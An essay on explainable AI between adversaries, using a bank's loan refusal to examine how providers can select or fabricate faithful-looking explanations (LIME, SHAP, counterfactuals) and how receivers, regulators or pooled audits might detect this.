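# Can explanations create trust between adversaries?

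## What it takes to convince someone who does not trust you

Explainable AI is the field of research that develops methods for showing why a machine learning model produced a particular output. It arose because many accurate models, such as deep neural networks and large collections of decision trees, have too many interacting parts for a person to follow. Lawmakers then adopted explanations as a safeguard for people who face automated decisions. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, establishes a right to an explanation (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025, *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*). Many people expect an explanation to make a decision, or the organisation behind it, more trustworthy. This expectation is easiest to defend when the explainer and the recipient want the same thing.

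A bank refuses an applicant a loan because a model scored her below the cut-off. She suspects that her ethnicity played a part and is thinking of suing. The bank has to give her its reasons, knowing that a lawyer may read them. The bank is the provider, the party that gives the explanation, and the applicant is the receiver, the party that the provider must convince.

The grounds on which the applicant could win depend on the law, which has just changed in the United States. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), a law firm's client guide, describes a rule that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published on 22 April 2026, with effect from 21 July. The rule removes the "effects test" from the federal regulation on equal credit. Under that test, a lender could be liable for a neutral criterion that fell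 harder on one group. It is unclear whether the courts will agree with the Bureau. Unequal treatment and the intentional use of proxies for ethnicity remain unlawful, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. In *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*, Steptoe expects state enforcement and private lawsuits to take over much of the federal role. An applicant who relies on the federal regulation therefore has to show more about what the bank did and intended, and the bank holds most of that evidence.

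### Three ways to explain a refusal

Much of the debate is about three methods that produce post-hoc explanations. A separate procedure generates the explanation after the decision, and the bank does not have to let anyone inspect the model. LIME and SHAP are feature attribution methods, which score how much each input contributed to one decision. The third method, counterfactual explanation, looks for a change to the inputs that would have reversed the decision.

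*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). The software generates many variants of the applicant's file and runs each through the model. It then fits a weighted sum of a handful of inputs to the resulting scores by minimising the squared error, counting errors more heavily for variants closer to the original. The weights on the inputs are the explanation. The applicant would read something like, "Your low income and your short credit history counted most against you."

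SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applies this rule to the gap between the model's average prediction and this applicant's score. Suppose the average is 0.60, and the expected score is 0.45 given only her income, 0.50 given only her credit history, and 0.30 given both. Income then accounts for a drop of 0.15 if it comes first and 0.20 if it comes second. SHAP averages over the possible orders, so income gets −0.175 and credit history −0.125, which together make up the gap of 0.30. The applicant would be told, "Your income lowered your score by 0.175 and your credit history lowered it by 0.125."

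A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, compute one by searching for the input closest to the real one that gets a different result. To measure closeness, they prefer to divide the size of the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies in the data, then add up the results. This favours answers that alter only one or two features. In their loan example, the applicant would learn: "With an annual income of £45,000 instead of £30,000, you would have received the loan."

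### Cooperative and adversarial contexts

Ribeiro and colleagues had in mind a user who wants to find a model's faults. In one demonstration, they used LIME to explain a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on unseen posts. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. Anyone who planned to use the classifier would be glad to learn this and could repair the data.

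An analyst at a bank who runs LIME and finds that postcode is standing in for ethnicity has found evidence against her employer. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) bases its argument on the difference between cooperative and adversarial contexts. In a cooperative context everyone shares a goal, as when programmers debug a model or a company develops a skin-cancer tool with the doctors who will use it. In an adversarial context the provider and receiver of an explanation have opposing interests, so each has reason to mislead or exploit the other. The provider knows that the receiver may use an explanation to attack the system, and so has an incentive to make the system incontestable rather than to give insight into it. Bordt and colleagues do not object to using the same methods for debugging or scientific research.

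Building trust is one of two reasons for wanting explanations that appear in both the philosophical literature and European legal texts. The hope rests on an analogy with human experts. We ask a doctor for reasons, compare them with what we know of good practice, and over the years come to trust the doctor if the reasons hold up. For this to work, the receiver must be able to test the reasons, and the provider must expect to deal with the receiver again. A provider who will never meet the receiver again loses nothing when a false explanation comes to light. Most loan applicants get one letter from a bank, but the bank deals with its regulator for decades, which is a reason to expect more candour with the regulator, though not a guarantee.

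The other reason is to help the applicant act. She may want to contest the refusal or do better next time, which lawyers and computer scientists call recourse. If the letter cites her income when the obstacle was her postcode, she may spend two years raising her income for nothing, or sue on the wrong ground. Both purposes therefore depend on the explanation's faithfulness, the degree to which it matches what the system does. In an adversarial context, the receiver cannot take faithfulness for granted.

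### Trust, reliance and hostility on both sides

Philosophers distinguish trust from reliance, which means planning around the supposition that something will happen. Most of the philosophers surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* treat trust as reliance plus something else, but they disagree about what else it requires. For Annette Baier it is an expectation of goodwill, which is why a friend can betray us but an alarm clock can only disappoint us. For Russell Hardin it is self-interest, because a trustworthy person wants the relationship to last and so takes the other's interests into account. Critics reply that he has described only reliability. The entry also makes two points that apply directly to the bank. Beyond some point, the more one person monitors another, the less she trusts him, and trust is not plausible between people who feel only antagonism toward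 each other.

On Baier's account, then, the applicant has no grounds for trusting the bank, and no letter is likely to supply them. She could still rely on what the bank tells her if somebody would catch a lie or if the bank would lose more than it gained by lying. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) calls this kind of dependence "reliance without trust". Hardin's account falls between this and trust in Baier's sense, since a bank that wants to keep its customers has a reason to be honest with them, but that gives it little reason to be honest with an applicant it has refused. Much of what adversaries can offer each other is verification, meaning a check whose result the receiver can rely on without trusting the provider.

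People's feelings of trust are a poor guide to whether a system deserves it. Under the stricter standard in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that making the system less trustworthy could change the trust. Experiments suggest that explanations may not produce this kind of trust, even when no adversary is involved. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites controlled studies in which explanations made people rely more on a system's advice without improving the decisions that people and system reached together. Explanations can also reduce trust that is deserved. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) reports experiments on software that acts on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, in which full explanations left people with less trust in a trustworthy system than no explanation did.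 Shorter explanations of why the system did one thing rather than another earned more trust than the full ones. The researchers suspect that people were put off by length and complexity, which are unrelated to whether an explanation is true.

The bank also has reasons to be suspicious. Wachter and colleagues write that organisations are reluctant to give explanations because these may reveal trade secrets, violate other people's privacy, or help people game the system. If the model counts open credit cards, for example, an applicant who learns this can close three of hers the week before she reapplies without becoming a safer borrower. A rival lender could collect enough explanations to start copying the bank's scoring.

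The receiver may also discount what she hears or refuse to accept it. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) draws on work in AI ethics to argue that people who have lived with surveillance, discrimination and exclusion may rationally distrust AI systems, whatever formal principles those systems comply with. Distrust is a problem for the honest bank too, because if its true letter reads exactly like one a discriminating bank would send, the applicant has no reason to treat the two banks differently.

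### A test for messages between adversaries

Wachter and colleagues take the sensitivity condition from the theory of knowledge: "If p were false, S would not believe that p." A belief that someone would hold whether or not it was true is not knowledge. By the same reasoning, a message should convince an adversary only to the extent that it is harder to send, or worse for the sender, when it is false.

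Probability theory makes this exact. Let the claim be that the bank's model made no use of the applicant's ethnicity or of stand-ins for it. The likelihood ratio of a message is the probability that she would receive it if the claim were true, divided by the probability that she would receive it if the claim were false. Multiplying her earlier odds by this ratio gives her new odds. Say that she starts out giving the claim one chance in four, which is odds of 1 to 3. Nearly every bank can produce a letter about low income, while an effective check would stop most of the discriminating ones:

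- Letter: 1/3 × (0.95 / 0.90) ≈ 0.35, so her belief in the claim rises from 25% to 26%.
- Check: 1/3 × (0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 6.33, so it rises from 25% to 86%.

The figures are invented, and in practice the receiver has to estimate both probabilities, which is the hardest part. The arithmetic still shows that polish and detail help only if a dishonest provider would struggle to match them. Penalties lower the second probability, because fewer banks will send a false letter if they risk a large fine. No ratio can move a receiver who gives the claim zero probability, since nineteen times zero is zero.

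The ratio also depends on the claim, and a true message can provide no evidence about the claim in dispute. For example, two models might both refuse this applicant at £30,000 and accept her at £45,000, but one of them would have accepted a white applicant at £38,000. The counterfactual letter is correct under either model, so she can learn something about income from it but nothing about discrimination.

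Günther and colleagues have a related general result. They take all the models that remain possible once the receiver has seen the decision, and keep only those that would also have produced the same explanation. An explanation counts as informative if the smaller set is less complex, on a standard measure of how flexibly a set of functions can fit data. Without strong assumptions, the common explanation methods fail this test. Counterfactuals are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP is uninformative if the model could be any decision tree. They become informative when the receiver knows, for example, that the tree is shallow or that the model's output cannot change abruptly. Günther and colleagues recommend that providers disclose such facts, but between adversaries the same test applies to a provider's claim that its model is simple.

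### The case for explanation as a bridge

Vasile (2025) argues in *Forging Digital Trust Across Borders* that explainable AI can help states that distrust each other build trust, because they can verify claims about AI systems instead of relying on each other's word. In one of his examples, a military ally runs 10,000 images of friendly, neutral and hostile forces through a partner's targeting model and uses an explanation method to see which pixels drove each classification. In another, delegations argue over a SHAP plot instead of trading assurances. He concedes that a sophisticated state could build a malicious system with plausible fake explanations, and calls for an "IAEA for algorithms", named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, to certify that explanations are accurate.

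Vasile's cases are proposals rather than reports of rival states doing any of this. In the targeting example, the explanation is persuasive mostly because the ally has access to the system and can pick the images and run the tests itself. If the partner had only sent a folder of plots, the ally would be in the same position as the loan applicant. Even with access, the ally would miss a hidden trigger that none of the 10,000 images set off, and hidden triggers are among the fears Vasile starts with.

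Wachter and colleagues make a more modest claim that holds up better. They think counterfactuals can serve both sides, because the applicant gets something she can use and the bank keeps its model closed. This is right for some purposes. If the letter gives her income as £30,000 and she earns £41,000, she has found an error in the data without trusting anybody. Counterfactuals can even expose discrimination. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, then asked what would have given each of five students an average score. For both of the black students, the answer combined a higher exam result with being white. But the researchers were looking for bias in a model they had built themselves, using data known for producing it. A bank can usually find an equally correct counterfactual that mentions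 only income.

Two years later, the same three authors were more guarded about attribution methods. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) warn that a local approximation can mislead a lay reader who does not know where it stops being accurate, and that it is not evidence that the model as a whole is trustworthy. They want interactive explanations that let people question and contest a decision. This would help the applicant, who could ask what would have happened with a different postcode, a question the bank does not want to raise. But the answer would help her only if it came from the model that refused her.

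## How a provider can choose among many valid explanations

A bank can mislead the applicant without telling her anything false. A competent analyst would defend many explanations for most refusals, and the bank decides which of them goes in the letter. Selection means choosing the defensible explanation that serves the provider. It is harder to catch than fabrication because the selected explanation is accurate but incomplete.

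### Why there is no single true reason

Suppose the bank's model refuses anyone with a low income or a short credit history, and this applicant has both. Correcting only one of them would not change the decision, so by that test neither caused the refusal. A Shapley calculation that compares her with someone who has neither problem splits the blame equally, because it averages over the order in which the problems are added, and whichever comes first turns the approval into a refusal. A counterfactual explanation is that she would have been approved with a higher income and a longer credit history. Each answer describes the model correctly, and any of them could be given in reply to "What was the reason?"

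Bordt and colleagues argue that complicated models normally allow many valid explanations of the same decision. Even an expert who could inspect every part of such a model would not find a "true internal reason" for its decision, since there is no mathematically unique way to divide it among the inputs. An explanation method can only report geometric facts, such as how steeply the score changes around the applicant's file or how far the file lies from the boundary between acceptances and refusals. Whoever designs the method chooses which of these facts to report. Researchers can rule out bad methods, such as those whose output stays the same when the model changes, but they have no standard for ranking the rest. Bordt and colleagues compare this to sorting data into clusters, where two different groupings can both be sensible.

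*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six explanation methods on eight models and four datasets. The methods often gave conflicting answers, which researchers call the disagreement problem, and practitioners had no principled way to resolve the conflicts. Bordt and colleagues identify four choices that let a provider exploit these conflicts in an adversarial context: the explanation method, its parameters, the exact shape of the decision boundary, and the reference dataset.

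### Choosing the method and its parameters

Bordt and colleagues trained a gradient boosted tree, a model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, on records from the 1994 US census. The model used 12 features to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and was right 87% of the time. They used four methods to explain its prediction for one person: two versions of SHAP, LIME, and a score based on DiCE, a program that generates counterfactuals. SHAP gave a large share of the importance to the person's age, whereas the DiCE score gave the largest share to capital gains. The methods gave similar answers for some people and almost entirely different ones for others. Bordt and colleagues accept that the methods measure different things, and say that this is their point, because the provider gets to choose what to measure.

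Counterfactuals give a provider even more choice. On German Credit, a public dataset that describes borrowers by 20 features, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, ran several counterfactual programs on one refused applicant from an Australian credit dataset. One program changed only the entry for the applicant's bank account, another changed only the entry for other investments, and a third changed all 14 features, including sex. By switching programs, a bank could include any feature it liked in its letter to the applicant, or leave most of them out.

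The bank can also keep the program and change its settings. With LIME, the analyst decides how many variants of the file to generate and how quickly their weight falls as they get further from the original. The variants are random, so a second run can give the features different weights, and the bank can rerun LIME until it likes the result. DiCE accepts a list of features it may change. If the bank leaves ethnicity off that list, its letters will never include the explanation that a different ethnicity would have led to a loan.

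The provider can also choose the rule for picking the best counterfactual. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) imagine a bank's model that rejects a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. The model would have accepted her as a man earning €28,000, or as a woman of 31 earning €26,000 in a permanent job. If the bank reports the counterfactual with the fewest changes, it has to send the one that mentions gender, which changes two features rather than three. If it reports the nearest counterfactual, with all features scaled from 0 to 1, it has to send the one with the permanent job, which is at a distance of 1.025 rather than 1.044. Both rules are standard, so a bank that looks at the candidates before announcing its rule can choose the distance rule and keep gender out of the letter.

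### Choosing the model

Even if the bank uses SHAP with fixed settings, it still chooses the model, and two models can make nearly the same decisions while their decision boundaries have different shapes. Bordt and colleagues used records of diabetes patients to train a linear regression and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The models were right 71% and 74% of the time and agreed on 94% of their predictions. Yet SHAP gave different explanations for a patient who received the same prediction from both models.

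Counterfactuals did not transfer well between models either. Bordt and colleagues took a typical person from German Credit who got the same decision from a boosted tree and a logistic regression, a standard linear method for yes-or-no outcomes. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for the tree also worked for the regression. On a breast cancer dataset, they found many single-feature changes that reversed a linear model's prediction but none that reversed a random forest's, although both models had similarly low error. The advice an applicant gets about what to change may therefore depend on which of two similarly accurate models the bank bought.

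Explanations differ partly because many explanation methods run the model on artificial cases, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of credit history. The training data contain nobody like this, so two models can treat such cases differently. A dishonest provider can exploit this to fake explanations, but the explanations will differ even if nobody intends it.

The type of model seems to matter most. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, a single-author preprint, Thackshanaramana (2026) made 93,510 comparisons between models on 24 datasets, keeping only pairs with identical predictions. In 35.4% of the pairs, the SHAP rankings of the features differed substantially (a rank correlation below 0.5). Rankings were mostly similar for models of the same type but often differed between tree-based and linear models. If education matters only when combined with experience, a tree can represent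 that interaction, but a linear model can't and spreads the effect over education, experience and anything correlated with them. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) reports a similar result for credit features such as past delinquencies and recent inquiries, whose order of importance varied among accurate models. If these results hold, a bank has little choice of explanations when it retrains the same type of model and much more when it switches to another type.

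### Choosing the reference group

SHAP divides up the gap between the applicant's score and the average score of a reference group, so someone has to choose that group. For a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the group's average value.

Say that the bank's score is 2 points for every £1,000 of income plus 3 points for every step on a neighbourhood rating from 0 to 20. The applicant earns £30,000. She lives in a prosperous minority neighbourhood that the bank nevertheless rates at 5, which gives her a score of 75. The bank can compare her with all applicants or only with applicants from her own neighbourhood:

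| Reference group | Average income | Average rating | Income's share | Neighbourhood's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | £35,000 | 15 | 2 × (30 − 35) = −10 | 3 × (5 − 15) = −30 |
| Her neighbourhood | £50,000 | 5 | 2 × (30 − 50) = −40 | 3 × (5 − 5) = 0 |

Both groups have an average score of 115, so either explanation has to account for the same 40 points. The first comparison attributes three quarters of the gap to where she lives, while the second attributes all of it to her income. The bank could defend the second comparison as like with like, but it can't attribute any of the gap to neighbourhood, because everyone in the group has the same neighbourhood rating. Bordt and colleagues produced the same effect with an artificial dataset of two groups. Using one group as the reference instead of the whole dataset moved almost all of the attribution from one feature to the other.

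US credit law has left lenders a similar choice. Lenders must disclose the principal reasons for a refusal, usually no more than four, and may not leave any principal reason out. But *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) reports that neither the statutes nor the regulation defined a principal reason. The official guidance it quotes suggested two methods. A lender could name the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who had only just passed, or below the average for all applicants. The two methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal. The guidance also allowed a lender to write "length of residence" without saying whether the residence was too short.

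### What the provider might want

Researchers have studied concealing discrimination more than any other motive, but Goethals and colleagues list others, which they group under avoiding liability, promoting beliefs and making money. The maker of a self-driving car could pick the explanation that attributes a crash to the weather or the passenger. A political group could use a model that predicts how well immigrants will integrate, and publicise the weight on language skills while playing down the weight on government support. An employer could tell a rejected candidate that knowing Python would have got her an interview, and sell advertising space beside that explanation to a company that teaches Python.

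Two of the scenarios from Goethals and colleagues apply to lending. In one, which they take from Barocas and colleagues, a bank that offers loans at different interest rates could tell an applicant how to qualify for the rate that earns the bank the most. A bank could also discriminate through its letters even if its model treated everyone fairly, and an audit of the model alone would not detect it. The bank would tell applicants it wanted as customers to borrow slightly less, and tell the others to double their income.

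These are scenarios, not documented cases. Goethals and colleagues also mention providers with better motives, such as one that avoids explanations that reinforce a stereotype, though they doubt that an unregulated company should make that decision.

### What selection does to evidence

When a provider can choose which explanation to give, the explanation is weaker evidence, even if it is entirely true. Suppose a fair model yields a harmless-looking explanation with probability 0.9 and a discriminatory model does so with probability 0.3. The applicant initially thinks the model is 50% likely to be fair. If the bank can produce only one explanation and it looks harmless, she should raise that estimate to 75%.

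Now let the bank generate ten explanations and send the one that looks best. A discriminating bank gets stuck only if all ten look bad, which has a probability of 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03. It can therefore send a harmless-looking letter 97% of the time, and a fair bank can do so practically always. The applicant's belief should change as follows:

- One fixed explanation: 0.90 / 0.30 = 3, so belief rises from 50% to 75%.
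- Best of two: 0.99 / 0.51 ≈ 1.94, so it rises to 66%.
- Best of five: 1.00 / 0.83 ≈ 1.20, so it rises to 55%.
- Best of ten: 1.00 / 0.97 ≈ 1.03, so it rises to 51%.

Much of the damage occurs once the bank has a second explanation to choose from. An applicant who does not realise that the bank had a choice will still go to 75%, though the letter justifies only 51%.

The calculation assumes that, for a given model, whether one explanation is harmless is independent of whether the others are. Real explanations of one model are likely to be correlated. If all ten always came out the same way, the bank would gain nothing by choosing, and the applicant should be 75% confident that the bank is fair. Suppose instead that the ten come out alike half the time and vary independently the other half. A discriminating bank can then send a harmless letter with probability 0.64 and a fair bank with probability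 0.95, so the applicant should be 60% confident that the bank is fair. The bank can partly offset the correlation by generating more explanations, and the hundred or more counterfactuals per person on German Credit suggest that it would not run out quickly.

The applicant might ask for the results of several explanation methods and check that they agree, but the bank has some control over that agreement too. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train a model so that different methods agree more closely about it, with an adjustable setting for the amount of disagreement. The researchers wanted to spare practitioners conflicting advice, but their technique makes agreement less reassuring between adversaries.

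### Giving the receiver several explanations

Many valid explanations can also help a loan applicant if she receives several of them. Goethals and colleagues cite research by Bove and colleagues for this view. Wachter and colleagues had already suggested that several diverse counterfactuals may be more helpful than the closest one alone. For example, an applicant who cannot earn more may be able to pay off a credit card.

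Several explanations can also be much better evidence than one. Suppose the applicant sees all ten from the example above and nine look harmless. If the explanations are independent, this result is about 2,800 times more likely if the model is fair than if it discriminates, so her belief that it is fair rises from 50% to over 99.9%. If only three look harmless, she can be almost certain that the model discriminates. Correlation between the explanations would weaken both conclusions, but the full set would still be much better evidence than the one explanation the bank would choose to show her.

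The value of extra explanations depends, however, on who picks them. If the bank generates ten explanations and sends her the three that look best, a discriminating bank will have three harmless ones to send 62% of the time. Her belief should then rise only to 62%, less than it would after a single explanation that the bank could not choose. Three harmless explanations picked at random would raise it to 96%, but a bank is unlikely to volunteer for random selection. Barocas and colleagues point out that a company that gives people more explanations, and more varied ones, eventually reveals the whole model.

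### Could a regulator fix the method in advance?

A regulator could take several of these choices away from the bank by prescribing the explanation method, its settings, the random seeds and the reference group. Goethals and colleagues want governments to agree on such standards. Hinns and colleagues want standards for each field, such as banking. If the rules allow only one explanation per refusal, the applicant in the calculation is back at 75%.

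A provider should have to disclose its rules for choosing explanations before it produces any. Hinns and colleagues show what can go wrong if it discloses its procedure afterwards, even with all of its code. In one of their examples, using census data, the provider avoids any counterfactual that changes sex, relationship or marital status, but claims to have picked those with the fewest changes. An auditor who checks the first ten people finds nothing wrong. Among the first 100, eight had a counterfactual available with fewer changes. If the provider claims instead to have minimised distance, checking ten people is enough to expose the false claim, because fewer counterfactuals tie on distance. By rerunning a disclosed procedure, an auditor can confirm that it could have produced the explanations, but can't find out what else the provider tried and left out.

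Even when rules are fixed in advance, the bank can still choose its model and training data. In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) kept SHAP as the explanation method and varied only the model. For each of 23 datasets, they trained an ordinary random forest and noted its most important feature. They then had automated software search for other models for an hour, and looked at those that were more accurate than the forest. In about a third of the datasets, the feature stayed in the top three in all of these models. In another third, it fell out of the top three in nearly all of them, so an analyst who wanted to play the feature down could have claimed to be choosing on accuracy alone. Datasets whose features carried overlapping information were the most open to this. A lender's data may well have such overlap, since income, occupation, postcode and spending habits are related.

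A model that gives the neighbourhood less weight is fairer if it changes who gets a loan, and the bank is welcome to look for one. But a model could also ignore the neighbourhood rating, rely on which shops the applicant uses, and refuse the same people, in which case only the attribution would change.

The regulator could go further and prescribe the type of model. Thackshanaramana's results suggest that this would remove much of the disagreement. Combining several nearly equal models into one can also make explanations more consistent, according to *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023), although the problem remains open. But a regulator that did this would be designing much of the bank's lending system, and the bank would still control the training data.

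Fixing the method does have the large advantage that the bank can no longer choose an explanation separately for each applicant. It can still choose its model, but it has to do so once for thousands of applicants. It could tailor the model to a particular complaint only by swapping models unnoticed, and cryptographic proofs can guard against that by showing that the prescribed method ran on a model fixed beforehand.

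### Would interpretable models solve the problem?

Firms could also avoid post-hoc explanations by using an inherently interpretable model, which is simple enough for a person to follow, such as a table of points or a short list of rules. In 2022, Bordt and colleagues expected these models to be harder to manipulate but knew of no research that had examined them in an adversarial setting. A year later, Goethals and colleagues saw no manipulation problem with them and called for research.

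Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025), in *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, have since studied one adversarial setting, though their adversary is a receiver who collects explanations to copy the model. They work with decision sets, in which an applicant is refused if she meets every condition of any one rule. They count an explanation as faithful if it contains every condition of a rule she met. It can omit the other rules she met and include further conditions that are true of her. Their algorithm adds the conditions that make the explanation apply to as few people as possible, so that a copyist learns little from it.

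A bank that wanted to hide something could use the same freedom. Suppose it has one rule that refuses anyone with a neighbourhood rating below 6, and another that refuses anyone with an income below £32,000 and less than three years of credit history. If both rules apply to an applicant, the bank can cite only the second and its explanation will be completely faithful. It can also add "and you are under 35". The longer statement is still true, since the bank refuses everyone who fits it, but she may conclude that her age counted against her when it did not. Zhong and colleagues defend the extra conditions because the bank could have split the rule into one for people under 35 and one for everyone else without changing any decision. This is logically correct, and they would add a notice that there may be other reasons, but the applicant would still be reading a reason that the bank had picked.

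Whether an interpretable model helps her therefore depends largely on whether the bank publishes it. If she could see all the rules, she could find the one about neighbourhoods herself. The bank would still have chosen those rules from several equally accurate sets, but anyone could examine how the choice affected different groups. Zhong and colleagues warn that a company may prefer to keep a black box if it cannot protect an interpretable model from copying.

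A bank that will not publish its model could at least commit to using a simple type. Hinns and colleagues note that linear scorecards have long been standard in retail banking, though the law does not require them. In a linear model, a higher income cannot raise the score for men and lower it for women. If the bank claimed to use one but told refused men that they should have earned more and refused women that they should have earned less, applicants could compare their letters and show that the claim was false.

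## Why a receiver can rarely check whether an explanation is true

A bank that selects among valid explanations still tells the truth, but it can also lie by citing a reason that played no part in the decision. Such a lie is usually no easier for the applicant to catch, because she sees only one decision and one letter, and a false reason can fit both. To test the reason, she would have to know how the bank decided other cases, or how it would have decided hers if her file had been different.

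### The bouncer problem

*Remote Explainability Faces the Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2020) compares a club bouncer to a company that explains its model's decisions. A bouncer who turns people away for their skin colour won't admit it, because such discrimination is illegal. He instead gives a reason they are likely to accept, such as their white shoes.

The formal version puts strict limits on the explanations a lying provider can give. Le Merrer and Trédan divide the inputs into legitimate features and protected ones, which the provider does not want to mention. A model counts as legitimate if changing the protected features never changes its decision. The provider has to explain every decision, and each explanation must describe the applicant's real file, agree with the decision she received, and give a rule that leads to that decision whenever its conditions hold. "We refuse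 everyone who earns less than £32,000" is such a rule, but "Your low income counted against you" is not, because it doesn't specify what happens to other people on low incomes.

Even under these conditions, the bank can deceive her. It runs its discriminatory model on her file and gets a refusal. It then builds a second model that ignores the protected features and also refuses her, and sends her an accurate explanation of that model. Le Merrer and Trédan call this the public relations attack. Finding a second model is easy because it has to agree with the real one only on her file. Exactly half of all possible legitimate models do, because each model that refuses her can be paired with one that reverses every decision and therefore accepts her.

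A single explanation therefore cannot expose a hidden reason. Whatever rule the bank sends, some fair model would also have refused her and produced the same rule.

The second model is easy to build when the first is a decision tree. Le Merrer and Trédan imagine a club that admits people in disguise only if they are under 60. For each visitor, the provider copies the tree, deletes the question about age, and keeps the branch that the visitor would have taken. The bouncer then tells a disguised visitor of 62 that the club does not let in disguised people. He admits a disguised visitor of 49 and tells her that the club allows disguises. Each explanation is plausible by itself, and the visitors can discover the lie only if they compare what they were told.

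### Catching the lie with pairs

Le Merrer and Trédan call two such visitors an incoherent pair, meaning two inputs that have identical legitimate features but get different decisions. A model has at least one incoherent pair if it uses the protected features and none if it ignores them. Testing every possible input would therefore reveal whether the model uses them, but there are usually far too many to test. Even if every feature were a yes-or-no question, 24 features would allow 16.8 million different inputs. Le Merrer and Trédan cite research that found up to 893 features in use for placing advertisements on Facebook.

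An incoherent pair proves that the protected features affected a decision. It proves deceit only if the provider claimed that they did not, as a bank that discriminates normally would. The proof also depends on how the examiner sorts the features. If she lists postcode as legitimate, a model that uses postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity will have no incoherent pairs. Le Merrer and Trédan deliberately leave such proxies aside.

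To see how hard the pairs are to find, they trained 30 small neural networks on a version of German Credit with 24 numerical features. They treated four as protected: employment, sex and marital status, age, and being a foreigner. For each network, they took 50 people from the dataset and gave each person the protected features of the other 49 in turn, which made 2,450 altered files. Changing all four features at once changed the network's decision in 4.25% of cases on average. Changing one feature at a time had less effect.

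If a fraction p of pairs is incoherent, the probability that n random pairs all look innocent is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 99% chance of finding at least one incoherent pair, that probability has to fall to 0.01. With all four features changed, this gives:

n = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − 0.0425) ≈ 106.04, or 107 pairs after rounding up.

Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, the preprint of the same work, put the number at 160. That is the right answer for 99.9% confidence, since ln(0.001) / ln(0.9575) is about 159.1. Their counts for the single features also fit 99.9%, although the ones for age and employment appear to have changed places. Recalculated for 99%, the figures are:

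| Protected features changed | Incoherent pairs | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and marital status | 0.27% | 1,704 |
| Age | 1.40% | 327 |
| Employment | 1.86% | 246 |
| Being a foreigner | 2.27% | 201 |
| All four | 4.25% | 107 |

The examiner can rely on these numbers only if she knows how often a pair would expose the model she is testing. In practice she doesn't, and the rate varied widely across the networks, with an average of 4.25% and a standard deviation of 3.13 percentage points. For a network one standard deviation below the average, she would need 409 pairs rather than 107.

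This is why finding no incoherent pairs proves so little. Suppose the applicant initially thinks the bank is equally likely to be fair or to discriminate, and none of the 107 pairs tested is incoherent. If a discriminating bank's model would have made 4.25% of pairs incoherent, she should now be 99% confident that the bank is fair. If it would have made only 0.27% incoherent, a discriminating bank had a 75% chance of passing the test, so her confidence should rise from 50% to just 57%.

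Strong discrimination is easier to find, as Le Merrer and Trédan show by relating incoherent pairs to approval rates. Suppose a bank approves 60% of files when they list the applicant as white and 48% of the same files when they list her as a minority. If it never favours the minority version of a file, 12% of the pairs are incoherent, and testing 37 pairs gives a 99% chance of finding one. The ratio of 48 to 60 is exactly 80%, the threshold below which a difference counts as a sign of discrimination under a US rule of thumb. If the second approval rate were 57%, the examiner would need 152 pairs for the same chance.

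A regulator with access to the model can easily make a few hundred queries, but an applicant would have to submit a few hundred loan applications, most of them containing false statements about who she is. Le Merrer and Trédan expect that a provider could block her by limiting the number of queries, and that it might recognise artificial applications. They found incoherent pairs more often, in 8.09% of cases, when they put random values into the protected features instead of copying them from real people, but random values also make the applicants less believable.

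An explanation doesn't help the examiner find incoherent pairs, because she finds them by comparing decisions. It might still give her a claim to disprove. If a club says it turned someone away for wearing white shoes, she can disprove this by finding someone in white shoes who was let in. But this only works if the explanation is a rule. If a bank uses SHAP to tell an applicant that her income lowered her score by 0.175, it can approve a hundred people with the same income without contradicting that explanation.

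### Pooling letters from many applicants

Since a single applicant can do so little, Le Merrer and Trédan suggest that users combine their observations, as researchers did when they ran 43 Uber accounts to study surge pricing. A charity could collect letters from thousands of people who applied to the same bank. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) works out how much data such a group would need.

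They treat an explanation as a region around the applicant's file, together with a simple rule that is supposed to match the model inside that region. For instance, the bank might claim that it refuses everyone between 30 and 40 who rents and earns less than £35,000. The local loss is the fraction of people in the region for whom the rule and the model disagree:

local loss = Pr(rule's answer ≠ model's answer, given that the person is in the region)

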